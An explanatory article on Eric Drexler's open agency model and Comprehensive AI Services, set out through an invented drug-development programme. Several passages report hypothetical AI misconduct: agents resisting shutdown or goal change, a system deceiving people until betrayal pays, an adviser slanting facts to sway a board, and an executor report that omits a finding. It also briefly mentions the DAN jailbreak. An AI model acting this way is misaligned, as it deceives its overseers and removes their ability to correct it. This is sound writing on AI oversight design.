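# The open agency model: dividing AI planning, evaluation, choice and execution instead of building one goal-pursuing agent

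## What is the open agency model, and what is it an alternative to?

The open agency model is a proposal for organising powerful AI systems so that no single system both decides what to do and does it. Some systems propose plans, others criticise and compare them, people use that advice to choose a plan, and further systems carry it out piece by piece under a schedule and a budget. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, set out the model in a short post, *The Open Agency Model*, in February 2023. "Agency" here means an organisation that does work for a client, such as a travel agency. "Open" distinguishes the model from a system whose planning nobody outside it can see.

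### The agent that plans in private

Drexler was arguing against a picture of advanced AI as a single system, far more capable than any person, that has goals, makes its own plans where nobody can inspect them, and carries them out, even against opposition. He calls such a system a unitary agent.

In computer science today, an agent is a system that pursues a goal. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), an ordinary software process executes a program, while an agent generates and revises courses of action with limited information, resources, authority and time. A goal is the outcome that the agent's behaviour serves, and a plan is the course of action that leads to it. Real agents settle for plans that are good enough, but the classic writing on AI risk describes idealised agents that choose whichever action they expect to best serve their goal.

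The picture of AI as a single goal-pursuing agent is old. Researchers have measured their aims against general human abilities since Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once imagined a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for solving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the picture its standard form, above all in his bestselling 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already made much of the argument, defending two theses about the goals a very intelligent machine would have.

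The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill does not determine which goals are worth having. A brilliant machine could work only at counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. He allows small exceptions, such as very simple systems that may lack the memory for complicated motives. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, not how hard it would be to give a machine a chosen goal.

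The other thesis, instrumental convergence, relies on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Bostrom claims that very different final goals give an agent the same instrumental ones. The machine that calculates pi, for example, will produce more digits if it still exists next year, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. It will also produce more if its goal stays the same, so it has a reason to stop anyone from rewriting that goal. More hardware and better algorithms would increase the number of digits too. The same reasoning applies if the goal concerns sand instead of pi, and it doesn't depend on the machine having malice or a survival instinct.

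A modest goal does not remove the problem by itself. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to recheck the count forever, as long as doing so sacrificed nothing it cared about. That condition matters for Drexler's proposal, which puts a price and a deadline on every task.

The claim that resources help with many goals does not by itself show that an actual superintelligent system will seek them. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* argues that the strength of the case that they will depends on which goals such systems are likely to have and how close they come to ideal rationality. Bostrom notes that an agent with equally powerful competitors may lose more than it gains by expanding.

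Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what people want from it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, making a system more intelligent does not by itself make it aligned. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct, change or stop it. Instrumental convergence implies that an agent has a reason to resist all three, because afterwards it would no longer serve its current goal.

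The same reasoning explains why the agent hides its plans. Bostrom's pi calculator cooperates with people only until it expects to compute more digits by turning on them, so a long record of good behaviour would not rule out betrayal. If the agent also has no serious rivals, it is what Bostrom calls a singleton, able to settle global policy alone. On Drexler's reading, this threat has also shaped the proposed remedies, which tend to call, openly or by implication, for a dominant aligned agent strong enough to suppress unaligned competitors worldwide.

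The rational-agent picture must be influential partly because it lets people predict a lot from few assumptions. Bostrom could use it to predict something about a machine that nobody had built and whose final goal nobody knew. Drexler objects, as he already had in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), that the rational agent began as an idealised human decision-maker, so the theory assumes something like a mind when an AI need only be a system that does a job.

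### Drexler's alternative

The large language models of early 2023 did not fit the picture of AI as a single goal-pursuing agent. A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then continues whatever text, or prompt, a user supplies. The same prompt with a different random seed can yield a different answer, so a user can ask for ten plans and discard at least nine. Drexler started from this, writing that such models generate varied outputs on request and do not seek goals. Because they learn by prediction, they pick up a good deal about the world, including how agents behave, and a better model of the world should make for better plans. The argument also covers other models that work from prompts, such as image generators. The prompt for a planning model might contain a goal, a budget and a rough sketch of the kind of plan the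 user has in mind.

This description of language models is now dated. AutoGPT, a program that makes a language model prompt itself in a loop, came out a few weeks after the post, and one reader asked whether such programs sometimes behave like unitary agents. Drexler had already acknowledged in a footnote that a pure language model can act out characters that behave like agents, and that some of these characters had threatened people and talked of world conquest. He classed agents built from language models as opaque and unitary, and thought they were perhaps not the best starting point for safe AI. So he argued in 2023 that systems without goals of their own can plan, but he did not claim that developers would leave them without goals.

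In the open agency model, generative models produce a range of plans, critics help people choose among them, and task-limited systems carry out the chosen plan in steps, each with a schedule, a budget and some way to hold someone accountable. In Drexler's most everyday example, travel planning, an AI system suggests itineraries, advises on the choice and then makes the reservations. He observes that people often use AI this way already, and argues that the pattern scales.

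| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Internal to the agent; by default they include gaining power | People supply them as prompts to several different models, which return varied plans |
| Plans | Internal to the agent, perhaps uninterpretable and in effect secret | People select among them with the help of independent comparison and evaluation |
| Actions | The agent performs them, possibly to overcome opposition | Various task-oriented systems perform them in small steps |
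| Control | People confront a powerful and possibly deceptive agent | Independent monitoring and evaluation guide the revision of plans |

The main difference is in the row on goals. A unitary agent has its own goal that persists across requests, while an open agency gets its goal from each request, so someone can change the goal by writing a different prompt.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), which describes a related scheme, fairly summarises the model as a set of components that people can influence and oversee, in place of an agent whose decision-making is a black box. It also mildly criticises Drexler for leaving it somewhat ambiguous which actions would count as best. The criticism is accurate, because his model is a way of organising work, and an open agency would adopt foolish goals from its users as readily as wise ones unless a critic or a person objected.

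One commenter on Drexler's post thought the unitary-agent column of his comparison was a straw man. The commenter argued that general AI will probably consist of several components anyway, that sensible developers will make it write out its plans, and that nothing prevents them from giving it time and budget limits. This is a fair objection to the comparison as Drexler drew it, because his two columns are pure types, and a single agent with a visible plan, a spending cap and a person who approves each stage falls between them. The open agency model is still distinctive in keeping proposing, judging, choosing and executing separate, so that other systems or people must judge and choose a plan before it is carried out.

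The open agency model is easily confused with a different proposal that has a similar name. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published by the researcher davidad in December 2022, proposes that people and AI systems build a formal model of the world that humans can understand. An algorithm would then use that model to verify, with mathematical guarantees, that a policy meets safety requirements before anyone deploys it. The forum tag page *Open Agency Architecture* adds to the confusion by crediting davidad and Drexler together. Most of the draft has since been replaced by Safeguarded AI, davidad's programme at the British research agency ARIA.

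### Four claims about safety

Drexler argues that four familiar AI safety problems look different when the work is divided this way. He discusses each in a line or two, without an experiment or proof, so his claims are best read as hypotheses supported by brief reasoning.

The argument about corrigibility starts with Bostrom's reason for expecting an agent to defend its goal against change. A planning model takes its goal from the prompt, so on Drexler's account it has no standing goal to defend.

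The argument about interpretability, meaning how well people can understand what a system is doing and why, is more practical. A unitary agent might hold its plan only as a pattern of activity inside a neural network. In an open agency, the planner has to output its plan in a form that other components can act on. Drexler adds, with caveats, that people may be able to read the plan too, and that reviewers can reject a plan that comes with a poor explanation. In a forum comment, he narrowed the claim, saying that people need to understand the proposals but have less need to understand the processes that produce them. He also conceded that using human language does not guarantee that humans will understand.

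The argument that an open agency has less motive to seek power depends on its tasks having limits on time and money. Open-ended goals, by contrast, can give an agent a motive to plan secretly to gain power.

The open agency model is meant to give people more than one chance to get alignment right. If a single agent is going to dominate the world, people may have only one chance to set its goals correctly. An open agency consists of many systems that people continue to develop and direct, so they can look for mistakes in each system and fix them.

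Drexler assumes AI systems that usually do approximately what humans intend, not perfectly aligned ones. He expects the separation of roles, the small steps, the visibility and the opportunities for control to make imperfect alignment techniques more effective and their failures less catastrophic. This requires much less exact alignment than a single dominant agent would, because a small error in that agent's goal could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

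Drexler does not assume that dangerous agents will never exist. Someone may build one, or one may emerge by accident, and an open agency in one company offers no protection from an agent in another. He argues that people should develop and deploy systems that together make catastrophically dangerous goals impossible to achieve. He thinks this requires no world-dominating AI, though it may require a degree of human coordination that he admits is difficult to reach. The post does not develop the proposal further.

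### Roles, occupants and the right kind of task

The open agency model describes roles and the relations between them. A role is a function, such as proposing plans or looking for faults in them, that a narrow program, a person or a general model could perform. As Drexler puts it, "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so every role could in principle go to an arbitrarily capable general model.

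Drexler added this note to head off a misunderstanding, but one commenter still took the proposal to mean giving an organisation access to subhuman AI tools, and asked what it added to what businesses were already doing with ChatGPT. Another reader replied that the tools would be superhuman. The commenter dropped the word "subhuman" but kept the question, which is a good one. If open agencies were safe only because their components were weak, progress in AI would soon make the model obsolete. In Drexler's account, safety has to come from how the agency is organised, including which systems see a proposal, who can approve it and how long an assignment lasts. An accountant and an auditor may have the same training, and the auditor provides a check on the accounts because the two hold different jobs. But relying on organisation also makes the claim of safety harder to establish, since a highly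 capable system might bring purposes of its own to its role.

Drexler accepts that unitary agents may be both efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks such as board games and driving, which individual people do with fast cycles of decision. The open agency model fits work for which people already form organisations, such as building a factory, deploying a communication system or developing a drug. Such work needs many skills and technologies, coordinated over time, and people who are accountable for the results. Drexler sees no good reason to merge exploratory planning, strategic decisions, project management, execution, reporting and auditing into one opaque process. He says the merger would have large drawbacks and any gain in simplicity would be illusory, but he gives no figures. He also does not draw a line between narrow and large tasks, and much work falls in between. Writing a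 large piece of software, for example, involves thousands of quick decisions by a single programmer, but also months of design, testing and review by other people.

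## How would an open agency carry out a large task?

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) divides a large task into four roles. Generative models compete to propose the best plans and write the best critiques. People choose a plan, advised by AI systems that compete to find problems and discuss the options. Specialised AI agents execute the plan as a series of small tasks, competing to give reliable results on time and within budget. Other specialised systems oversee the work by checking budgets, milestones and compliance with regulations, and report to people.

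He had drawn up a similar list in *Role Architectures* (2023), published a month after his post on the open agency model: proposing, evaluating, selecting, enacting and updating plans. People have filled roles like these in every large human undertaking, and he does not present either list as an invention. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), he points out that human-built spacecraft reach the Moon although no single person understands everything involved. He claims the arrangement would still work if AI systems far more capable than people filled most of the roles.

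Drexler describes each role in a sentence or two and does not follow one large task from beginning to end. Drug development is a good example because he lists it among the tasks that suit an open agency. Suppose a medical foundation has $200 million and eight years to develop a drug for a disease that slowly scars the lungs. The foundation, its programme and all their numbers are invented for illustration.

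The programme would go through seven steps. Drexler says that people choose the plan and that an open agency discards most of what its models generate. The other entries under "authority" and "discards" are inferences from his descriptions.

| Step | Input | Output | Authority | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A wish, a budget, some limits | A prompt | The client | Earlier drafts |
| Proposal | The prompt | Several different plans | None: a proposal starts nothing | Weak candidates within each plan |
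| Criticism | The prompt and all the plans | Faults, comparisons, a shortlist | Advisory | Most of the plans |
| Choice | The shortlist, with advice | One chosen plan | People | The other finalists, though a file copy is useful |
| Execution | One task with a scope, a budget and an end date | Results | The executor, within its task | Failed attempts |
| Monitoring | The plan and the records of the work | Reports | People, acting on the reports | Very little |
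| Revision | Results, reports and the money left | A changed plan or a new one | People, at least for large changes | The remaining steps of the old plan |

### The request

The process starts with a prompt for a plan. Drexler compares this to giving an image model part of a picture and having it fill in the rest. In its prompt, the foundation might ask for a drug that patients can take at home, give the budget and deadline, forbid experiments outside licensed laboratories, and attach the outline of a programme that worked for a related disease.

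Few clients could write all that without help. The engineering design section of Drexler's 2019 report describes how AI systems could provide it. One system talks with the client and turns words, sketches and references to older designs into an informal description. Another turns that description into a technical specification. The client goes back and forth with both systems as the objectives become clearer.

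The report also suggests training models on sources such as news, history, law and fiction to predict what people approve and disapprove of. Such models could supply requirements that nobody thought to mention. For example, no one at the foundation would write down that a lung drug must not cause blindness, but a model of human disapproval could add that constraint. If a model predicts that people would be concerned about something but is uncertain whether they would approve, the system should ask them.

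### Twelve plans and four critics

The foundation gives its prompt to four models from different developers, and each produces three plans from different random seeds. One plan is to adapt a pill that doctors already prescribe for another disease. Another is to develop a new molecule for patients to inhale. Drexler calls each run an episodic task, meaning that the model starts with fixed parameters and no memory of earlier runs, and the job ends when it delivers the plan. He notes that proposing a long-term plan can be a short-term task, so a model might spend an hour on a plan that covers eight years.

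A lot of the searching happens before anyone sees a plan. In the engineering design section of the 2019 report, the process centres on a loop that generates candidate designs, simulates them, and scores them against the objectives and constraints. A shared library stores useful results for later designs. A drug programme could run thousands of molecules through the same loop, but engineers can simulate a bridge far better than anyone can simulate a drug in a patient. More of the testing has to wait until people carry out the plan, so execution and revision matter more in medicine than they do for bridges.

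Four critics then receive the prompt and all twelve plans. One looks for toxicity, one checks the trial designs and their statistics, one estimates manufacturing costs, and one considers patients' interests and the law. A single general model could fill all four roles. Drexler argues in *Role Architectures* that adding roles takes little extra work, since similar roles may need only different prompts, and ordinary software can pass text between a proposer and a critic.

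Nine plans drop out. Two cost more than $200 million, three rely on trials too small to detect the predicted effect, one would enrol patients without telling them about an existing treatment, and three are nearly identical to better plans.

Although the critics formally only advise, a board that sees just three of the twelve plans has already lost most of its choice. Staff can still go through the rejects when there are twelve plans, but nobody could do so with twelve thousand, and the shortlist would amount to a decision. This step also assumes that the critics find serious faults and report them honestly, which is probably the most disputed assumption in the model.

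### The board's choice

No formula can settle the choice among the three finalists. Adapting the existing pill would cost $70 million, take four years and probably help patients a little. The new inhaled drug would use the whole $200 million and all eight years, with a small chance of a large benefit. The antibody falls between them on cost and benefit but would require a hospital visit every month.

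The 2019 report recommends presenting options in this way. People's preferences often can't be reduced to a single number, so Drexler would have advisory systems offer a set of options with different costs, benefits and risks. He would apply Pareto criteria, dropping any option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The best finalist then depends on what the board cares about.

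An adviser could still influence the board's choice by slanting the facts. Drexler's remedy concerns what the developers reward in training. If they reward results, the adviser's score for recommending the inhaled drug is roughly *p* × *b*, where *p* is the chance that the board accepts the advice and *b* is the expected benefit if it does. If *b* is 80 points and an honest description gives *p* = 0.3, the score is 24. Playing down the risks might raise *p* to 0.6 and the score to 48 without making the plan any better.

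Drexler proposes rewarding the adviser only for *b*, the expected result if the client follows the advice. The adviser then scores 80 no matter how it describes the risks, so it gains nothing from manipulating the board.

This removes one incentive to mislead, but the estimate of *b* could still be wrong. Drexler says the quality of the assessment still depends on the AI's competence. He also warns that competition may favour advisers that tell clients what they like to hear, as it already favours news that spreads whether or not it is true. If the foundation picked its advisers by how satisfied its board members felt, it could bring back an incentive to mislead.

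Drexler's 2023 post left some readers unsure whether people would make the choices. One commenter worried that the human components would make the process slow. Another pointed to the arrows in Drexler's diagram and replied that an AI model of people's preferences could do the evaluating. The first commenter admitted to having misunderstood the proposal and dropped the objection. But that commenter's original interpretation was closer to Drexler's view, since he wrote in *Role Architectures* that "choice is a human function", which AI systems support through evaluation and explanation.

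In the 2019 report, he explains why he expects people to keep this function. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and long-term strategy rarely has to be settled in seconds. Even under time pressure, he writes, a decision maker could scan a menu of good options and make a gut choice. The foundation's board takes a month and picks the inhaled drug.

### The first five per cent

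The board releases only five per cent of the $200 million, or $10 million, for the first year. By the end of that year, the programme must make forty candidate compounds, test them in cells and animals, and report whether any is safe and strong enough to continue.

Several systems share the work, and none of them wrote the plan. In the 2019 report, Drexler says that conventional objectives are limited in purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. His example is a system that studies cancer biology by performing experiments in particular laboratories. A chemistry system at the foundation might have until June and $3 million to make the forty compounds in one named laboratory, within that laboratory's permit for hazardous waste. A different system analyses the animal tests, and another drafts the report.

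In *Role Architectures*, Drexler calls fault tolerance arguably the most crucial aspect of safe alignment. He wants the stakes of any single proposal, evaluation, explanation or action to be low, so that an occasional serious mistake does limited damage. If the chemistry system wastes its entire budget, the foundation loses $3 million and some months.

Some dangerous actions are cheap, however, so a spending cap does little to prevent them. A laboratory can make something very poisonous for much less than $3 million, and the first dose in a human volunteer costs little but can kill. The limits on scope and side effects have to address these dangers, and they are harder to write than a budget.

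Drexler also thinks a system with a narrow role is easier to secure than a public chatbot. Soon after Microsoft connected a language model to its Bing search engine in 2023, the chatbot, called Sydney, behaved badly with users. People also found prompts, such as one called DAN, that got ChatGPT to ignore its rules. Drexler blames the way companies deployed these systems, which let anyone type in anything for any purpose. The chemistry system at the foundation gets specified inputs and can take a limited set of actions, so its developers have to ensure good behaviour in far fewer circumstances.

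The executors need some lasting memory so that the programme can build on its own results. Drexler accepts this in a focused setting. The chemistry system could add each compound and its test results to a library that later runs consult. He wants the entries to describe real things and processes, so that people can audit where a piece of knowledge came from and how systems have used it. He concedes that easily readable memory may be less useful or harder to build.

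A person or an AI system also has to divide the plan into tasks and assign them. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler describes an increasingly common type of AI system in which one model directs specialised agents. Such a system would suit the foundation, but a model that directs the agents for eight years, receives all their results and decides what each does next would have much in common with the unitary agent Drexler wants to avoid. The foundation could reduce this risk by giving the directing model one milestone at a time and starting afresh for the next.

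### Watching the work

Monitoring systems receive the plan, the invoices and the laboratory records, and report to the foundation's staff. After nine months, one system detects signs of liver damage in animals that received either of two compounds. The executor's report mentions the damage for only one of them. The staff drop both compounds.

In the 2025 essay, the monitors assess the work and report to people. In the 2019 report, Drexler has AI systems watch for potential problems and warn of them, "or … intervene and forestall them". The power to intervene matters when people may not respond in time. In a clinical trial, for example, if three patients who took the same dose have trouble breathing on a Saturday night, a response at the next board meeting would come too late.

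The 2019 report offers a way round this. Drexler observes that American planners have revised nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy provides for swift and overwhelming counterstrikes. People can deliberate slowly about a plan that contains fast responses. The foundation's board could therefore decide months in advance that all dosing should stop after a certain number of serious reactions, and a monitoring system could apply that rule within minutes.

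Elsewhere in the report Drexler distinguishes three kinds of human involvement in research. People can participate in the work, guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it to intervene if needed. He argues that guidance and monitoring need not slow research, because people can do both from outside the research loop. But he makes that argument for basic research on AI technology. A drug trial is an application in the wider world, and Drexler says such applications raise different concerns and often call for extensive human involvement.

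### The trial fails

At the end of the fourth year, a trial with 300 patients finds that the inhaled drug works no better than a placebo. The programme has spent $90 million.

In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Drexler writes that sensible plans always include plans for revising them in light of things like experience, obstacles and new goals. The foundation's plan already provided for a failed trial. The executors stop dosing, the monitors check that the data are complete, spending pauses, and the proposers get a new prompt that gives the trial results, the remaining budget of $110 million and a deadline four years away.

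One new proposal is to run a second trial of the inhaled drug with patients in an early stage of the disease, on the grounds that it helped them in the first. The critic for trial statistics objects that anyone who splits a failed trial into enough groups will find one that did well by chance. Another proposal is to go back to the existing pill, which still fits the budget and schedule. The board chooses the pill, and the later tasks in the old plan, including building an inhaler factory, never begin.

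Drexler writes in the 2026 essay that assessment provides feedback for revising "both means and ends", so the goal itself can change too. After seeing how little the inhaled drug did, the board might decide to spend the money on earlier diagnosis instead. The new goal would go into a new prompt, just as a new budget would.

The failure does show that some tasks include a large step that cannot be usefully divided, whoever carries it out. Releasing money by milestones saved the foundation $110 million, but the trial was still expensive because it needed enough patients to give a clear answer. A trial with half as many patients would not have been half as useful.

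### Curing cancer without kidnapping anyone

Drexler had already considered medicine in the 2019 report, in reply to an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Soares imagines a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming "the human". That instruction alone would not stop the system from stealing resources, covering the Earth with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people as test subjects, all of which might speed up the research.

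Drexler starts with the example of medical research. Curing cancer involves very different jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating money and treating patients. Competitors and reviewers examine the research, while regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups oversee it. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of this as one task for one generic system to learn. It is more natural to automate the jobs separately and coordinate the results.

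He then argues that human oversight is part of the task. Law, regulation and institutional rules typically require it when researchers invest resources, experiment on living subjects or treat patients. AI could improve this oversight. One system could describe the likely consequences of each research proposal for people, and another could predict which parts would worry them, so that reviewers can spend their limited time on those parts.

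Soares's example also seems to require a complete definition of human welfare, since anything the definition omits could go wrong. Drexler replies that AI systems have learned to translate well even though nobody has a formal specification of a good translation, and he expects the same to be true of many biomedical tasks.

In the foundation's programme, a kidnapping would require several failures. A proposer would have to include it in a plan, the critics would have to miss it or keep quiet, the board would have to approve the plan, and an executor with authority over one laboratory would have to go out and seize people. This is a strong answer to the danger Soares describes, in which a system takes a badly worded goal literally.

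It is weaker against harms that look acceptable in a written plan. For example, a trial might recruit poor patients who do not understand what they are agreeing to, and a board might approve it. Drexler admits in the same report that models of human approval can assess a plan's intended consequences but may miss unintended ones that nobody can predict.

The reply also applies only to people who organise the work in his way. He says that if safety need not greatly slow development, unsafe development is best seen as a risk from bad actors. A company that handed all of cancer research to one capable agent because that seemed convenient would also count as such a risk, even if nobody there had bad intentions.

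Engineering design is an easier case for Drexler than medicine. The 2019 report argues that oversight adds value in design because designers need to know what the client wants. When a client rejects three kitchen layouts, for example, the designer learns how to improve the fourth. In medicine, oversight often protects someone other than the client, such as a patient in a trial that the foundation pays for, so the client and the patient may want different things from it.

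### Planning a trip

The same steps work on a smaller scale for planning a holiday. Suppose a traveller asks an AI system to plan five days in Lisbon for under €1,200, with no flights before eight in the morning. The system returns six itineraries. In response to a second prompt, it looks for faults and notes that one connection allows only 35 minutes and that one hotel is beside the airport. The traveller picks an itinerary. A booking program then receives permission to make only those reservations, up to the agreed sum.

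Two days before departure, the airline cancels the flight. The booking program may rebook on its own if the change costs less than €100, and otherwise it has to ask. It finds a flight for €60 more.

The traveller is client, board and overseer, and one model both proposes and criticises. In Drexler's terms this is still an open agency, because the roles are distinct even if the same system fills several of them. The checking is weaker than at the foundation, since a model may well miss the same things in both roles, but this hardly matters for a holiday, where the worst likely result is a bad hotel.

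### What Drexler leaves open

Drexler refers readers to another of his essays, *How to harness powerful AI*, for a deeper account of the model. The works that describe this process leave open several practical questions that a real foundation would have to answer before it started.

People supply the goals, but Drexler does not say which people. At the foundation, the patients, the scientists and the finance director would write three different prompts, and whoever writes the prompt that is used shapes all twelve plans before any critic sees them. The critics need prompts too. In *Role Architectures*, Drexler suggests that AI systems could help design the roles, since planning the workflow is one of the tasks within it. This could save a lot of effort, but it would also give a model some influence over how people check its work.

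Drexler also doesn't explain how to score the critics, although he wants them to compete. A critic that earns points for each fault it finds will list many trivial ones. If it earns points only for faults that later turn out to be real, the foundation waits years for the score and never learns whether the critics were right about the plans it rejected. Drexler's idea of rewarding an adviser for results if the client follows its advice doesn't fit critics well, because they mostly recommend against things.

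In the 2026 essay, executors have "defined authority and resources", but the essay doesn't specify how to define them. The closest thing to a rule is the 2019 suggestion that a system should consult people when it expects them to be concerned and is unsure they would approve, which leaves open how concerned or unsure it must be. The chemistry system would constantly interrupt its supervisors if that threshold were low, but might switch to a more toxic solvent without telling anyone if it were high.

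Revising the plan raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Drexler writes in the four-role statement that "plans can be updated in response" to the monitors' reports, but this does not settle who updates them. Abandoning the inhaled drug obviously needs the board's approval, while moving an experiment to another laboratory probably does not. Other changes are less clear, such as adding fifty patients to a trial, which costs money and exposes more people to a drug that may not work.

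Small changes can also add up. One reader of the 2023 post argued that even if every component is mostly aligned, there will be immense pressure in an open agency to obtain larger budgets. A programme's budget could grow by two per cent at every milestone, with a sensible reason each time, and after ten milestones it would be over a fifth larger than the board approved.

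## How did the model grow out of Drexler's account of AI services?

In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler dated his thinking about AI safety to around 1990, when he discussed the subject with Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write up the ideas, and Drexler blamed his delay in doing so on "decades of procrastination". He did not say what the two had concluded, so the story shows only how long he had been interested.

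Drexler first wrote up his account in a series of Google Docs, which he released between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. In January 2019 the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he and Bostrom both worked, published them as *Reframing Superintelligence*. The forty sections overlap and, as he admits in the preface, don't always use the same terms. They share a picture of advanced AI as an expanding set of capabilities, with agents as one optional way of using them.

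In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the ideas with Drexler, notes a parallel with Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology. Drexler had advocated nanotechnology as precise manufacturing instead of machines that copy themselves. His account of AI similarly replaces a machine that improves itself with a production process that people run.

### Intelligence as a supply of services

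Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person who wants a letter in French, or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, the route-planning software is a client of the software that detects pedestrians. He thinks the language of goals better suits a machine that pursues its own ends, which has no client.

Some services need agents. In the London talk, Drexler said he was inclined to call any system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world and is best understood as directed towards goals, as a self-driving car is. A translation program isn't an agent by this definition, because it only turns one string of characters into another, even if it contains more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has and translates better as a result. The services model allows for both kinds of system and treats agents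 as products that developers may choose to make.

Drexler's account of general intelligence starts from the observation that a generally intelligent system must be able to develop new skills, since a long, fixed list of them is not enough. For people who use AI, a new skill matters because it makes a new service possible. So a collection of systems that can develop and supply whatever new service people ask for has general intelligence, even if none of its members does. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In London, he said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), without suggesting that the result must be an agent.

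Suppose a museum wants to read eighteenth-century letters handwritten in Georgian, and no program can do it. One AI service discusses the request with the museum's staff and asks what accuracy they need. Others collect examples, then design, train and test a neural network. Another watches for errors after release and reports them for use in the next version. The museum now has a program that can read the letters, although none of the services that built it learned to read Georgian.

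Drexler writes of "asymptotically" comprehensive services, meaning that the range of services and their quality keep growing towards no particular limit. He told the London audience that he was probably abusing the word "asymptotically".

Under this definition, general intelligence does not have to be a single agent. But the definition does not show that a collection of services would perform as well as a single agent, which Drexler's critics questioned.

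### Improvement without a self

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers on AI risk mostly imagined a single agent that repeatedly rewrites itself out of sight, getting better at it each time. Drexler also describes an intelligence explosion, but one that doesn't depend on such an agent.

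Drexler assumes that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. Better tools will improve research across the field, and that research will produce better tools, without any program having to change its own code. Stable systems build the next stable systems, and engineers can test each one before release.

The argument depends mostly on its opening assumption that AI will reach every human task, and people who doubt this can reject the conclusion. A senior person at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had told Drexler that choosing the settings that govern a network's training would always need human judgment. DeepMind then published a method that chose them better than people did. By 2018 other programs were designing neural networks better than human experts could, but people still had to define the range of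 designs to search, and Drexler expected the field to depend on human insight for some time.

Drexler also argues that an agent able to improve itself must already be good at developing AI, and that its makers would have had that skill earlier, in weaker systems, and could have used it for ordinary research. By the time anyone could build a runaway self-improver, the world would already have powerful services, including some that could help to contain one. But those services would also make such agents easier to build, and he thinks people will probably build them unless someone actively prevents it. He adds that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

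A fast feedback loop can be dangerous even if no single agent is improving itself. Drexler thinks the loop would be easy to control, since basic research produces components and does not act on the world directly. But he also expects it to bring crime, military instability and economic disruption sooner than people anticipate, because capabilities could advance surprisingly fast.

The idea that no system needs to change itself rests on separating learning from competence. People call children intelligent when they learn quickly and experts intelligent when they solve hard problems. An expert would still be brilliant at the work after taking a drug that blocked new long-term memories. In humans the two abilities grow together, but AI developers routinely separate them. They train a system, then release a fixed version that does the work without learning from it. They can also pool experience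 in a way people cannot, for example by collecting data from millions of miles of driving each day, training one improved version and sending it to every car.

This matters for safety because people use the same fixed version that engineers test, whereas a system that keeps learning may change after it passes the test.

Language models have since complicated the distinction. A released model has fixed parameters, but it can learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its prompt and lose what it learned when the session ends. Drexler's point still holds for what the model stores in its parameters, but it is a weaker guide to what the model can do, since no test before release can cover every task the model might learn from a prompt.

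### Many narrow systems

Drexler expected the services to come from many different systems. Human organisations already exceed any individual's abilities by dividing the work. A chemical company employs people who know organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and they can train at the same time because each subject depends little on the others. Drexler thinks the same considerations apply to machines. Merging all this work in one opaque system would reproduce the divisions but hide them.

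He also sketches how to match each request to the right service in a large pool. He pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region, like a tile on a floor. A broader service is a larger tile, and a gap between tiles represents a service that nobody has developed yet.

Deep learning suggests a way to match tasks to services. A neural network can turn the description of a task into a list of numbers, called a vector, and do the same for each service. Cosine similarity is a common measure of how close two vectors are. To calculate it, the computer scales both vectors to length one, multiplies each number in one by the matching number in the other, and adds the results. With only two numbers per vector, a request at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a service at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.28 against a service at (0.8, −0.6), so the system picks the first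 service. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers. Two random vectors of that size nearly always score close to zero, so a high score is unlikely to be chance. Drexler cites the Chinese company Alibaba, which used this method to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

If no tile covers a request, it goes to a slower and more expensive service that develops a new one, for example by training a network on similar tasks. If that fails too, the request goes to systems that carry out AI research more broadly. A pool organised this way would have the open-ended ability that Drexler calls general intelligence. He regards the matching method as a promising guess, and says the picture of tiles would remain useful even if engineers found a better method.

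Drexler's most interesting evidence is a translation system from 2017. A managing component sent sentence fragments to a few small networks chosen from thousands. The networks all had the same design, but during training they came to specialise in particular features of grammar and meaning. He took this as a sign that specialisation emerges even in tasks that look indivisible. The specialists also developed inside a single system, in roles that no person assigned, which is close to what Ngo thought would happen.

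### From a pool to an organisation

The services model concerns AI as a whole and the form that very general capabilities will take. A pool of services that matches each request to the best available system doesn't settle who does what in a particular large task. For example, a foundation that spends eight years on a lung drug needs to know who can release the money, who reads the plans and who can stop the trial.

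In July 2023 Drexler revisited the report in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* and explained the difference in similar terms. The 2019 discussion of tiles described a relatively flat and changing organisation of systems. The open agency model, from February 2023, describes flexible but relatively stable patterns of delegation, which he thought corresponded more closely to how AI was developing.

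Most of the components, such as competing critics and the menu of options, were already in the 2019 report. The 2023 posts arranged them into a sequence for one consequential task.

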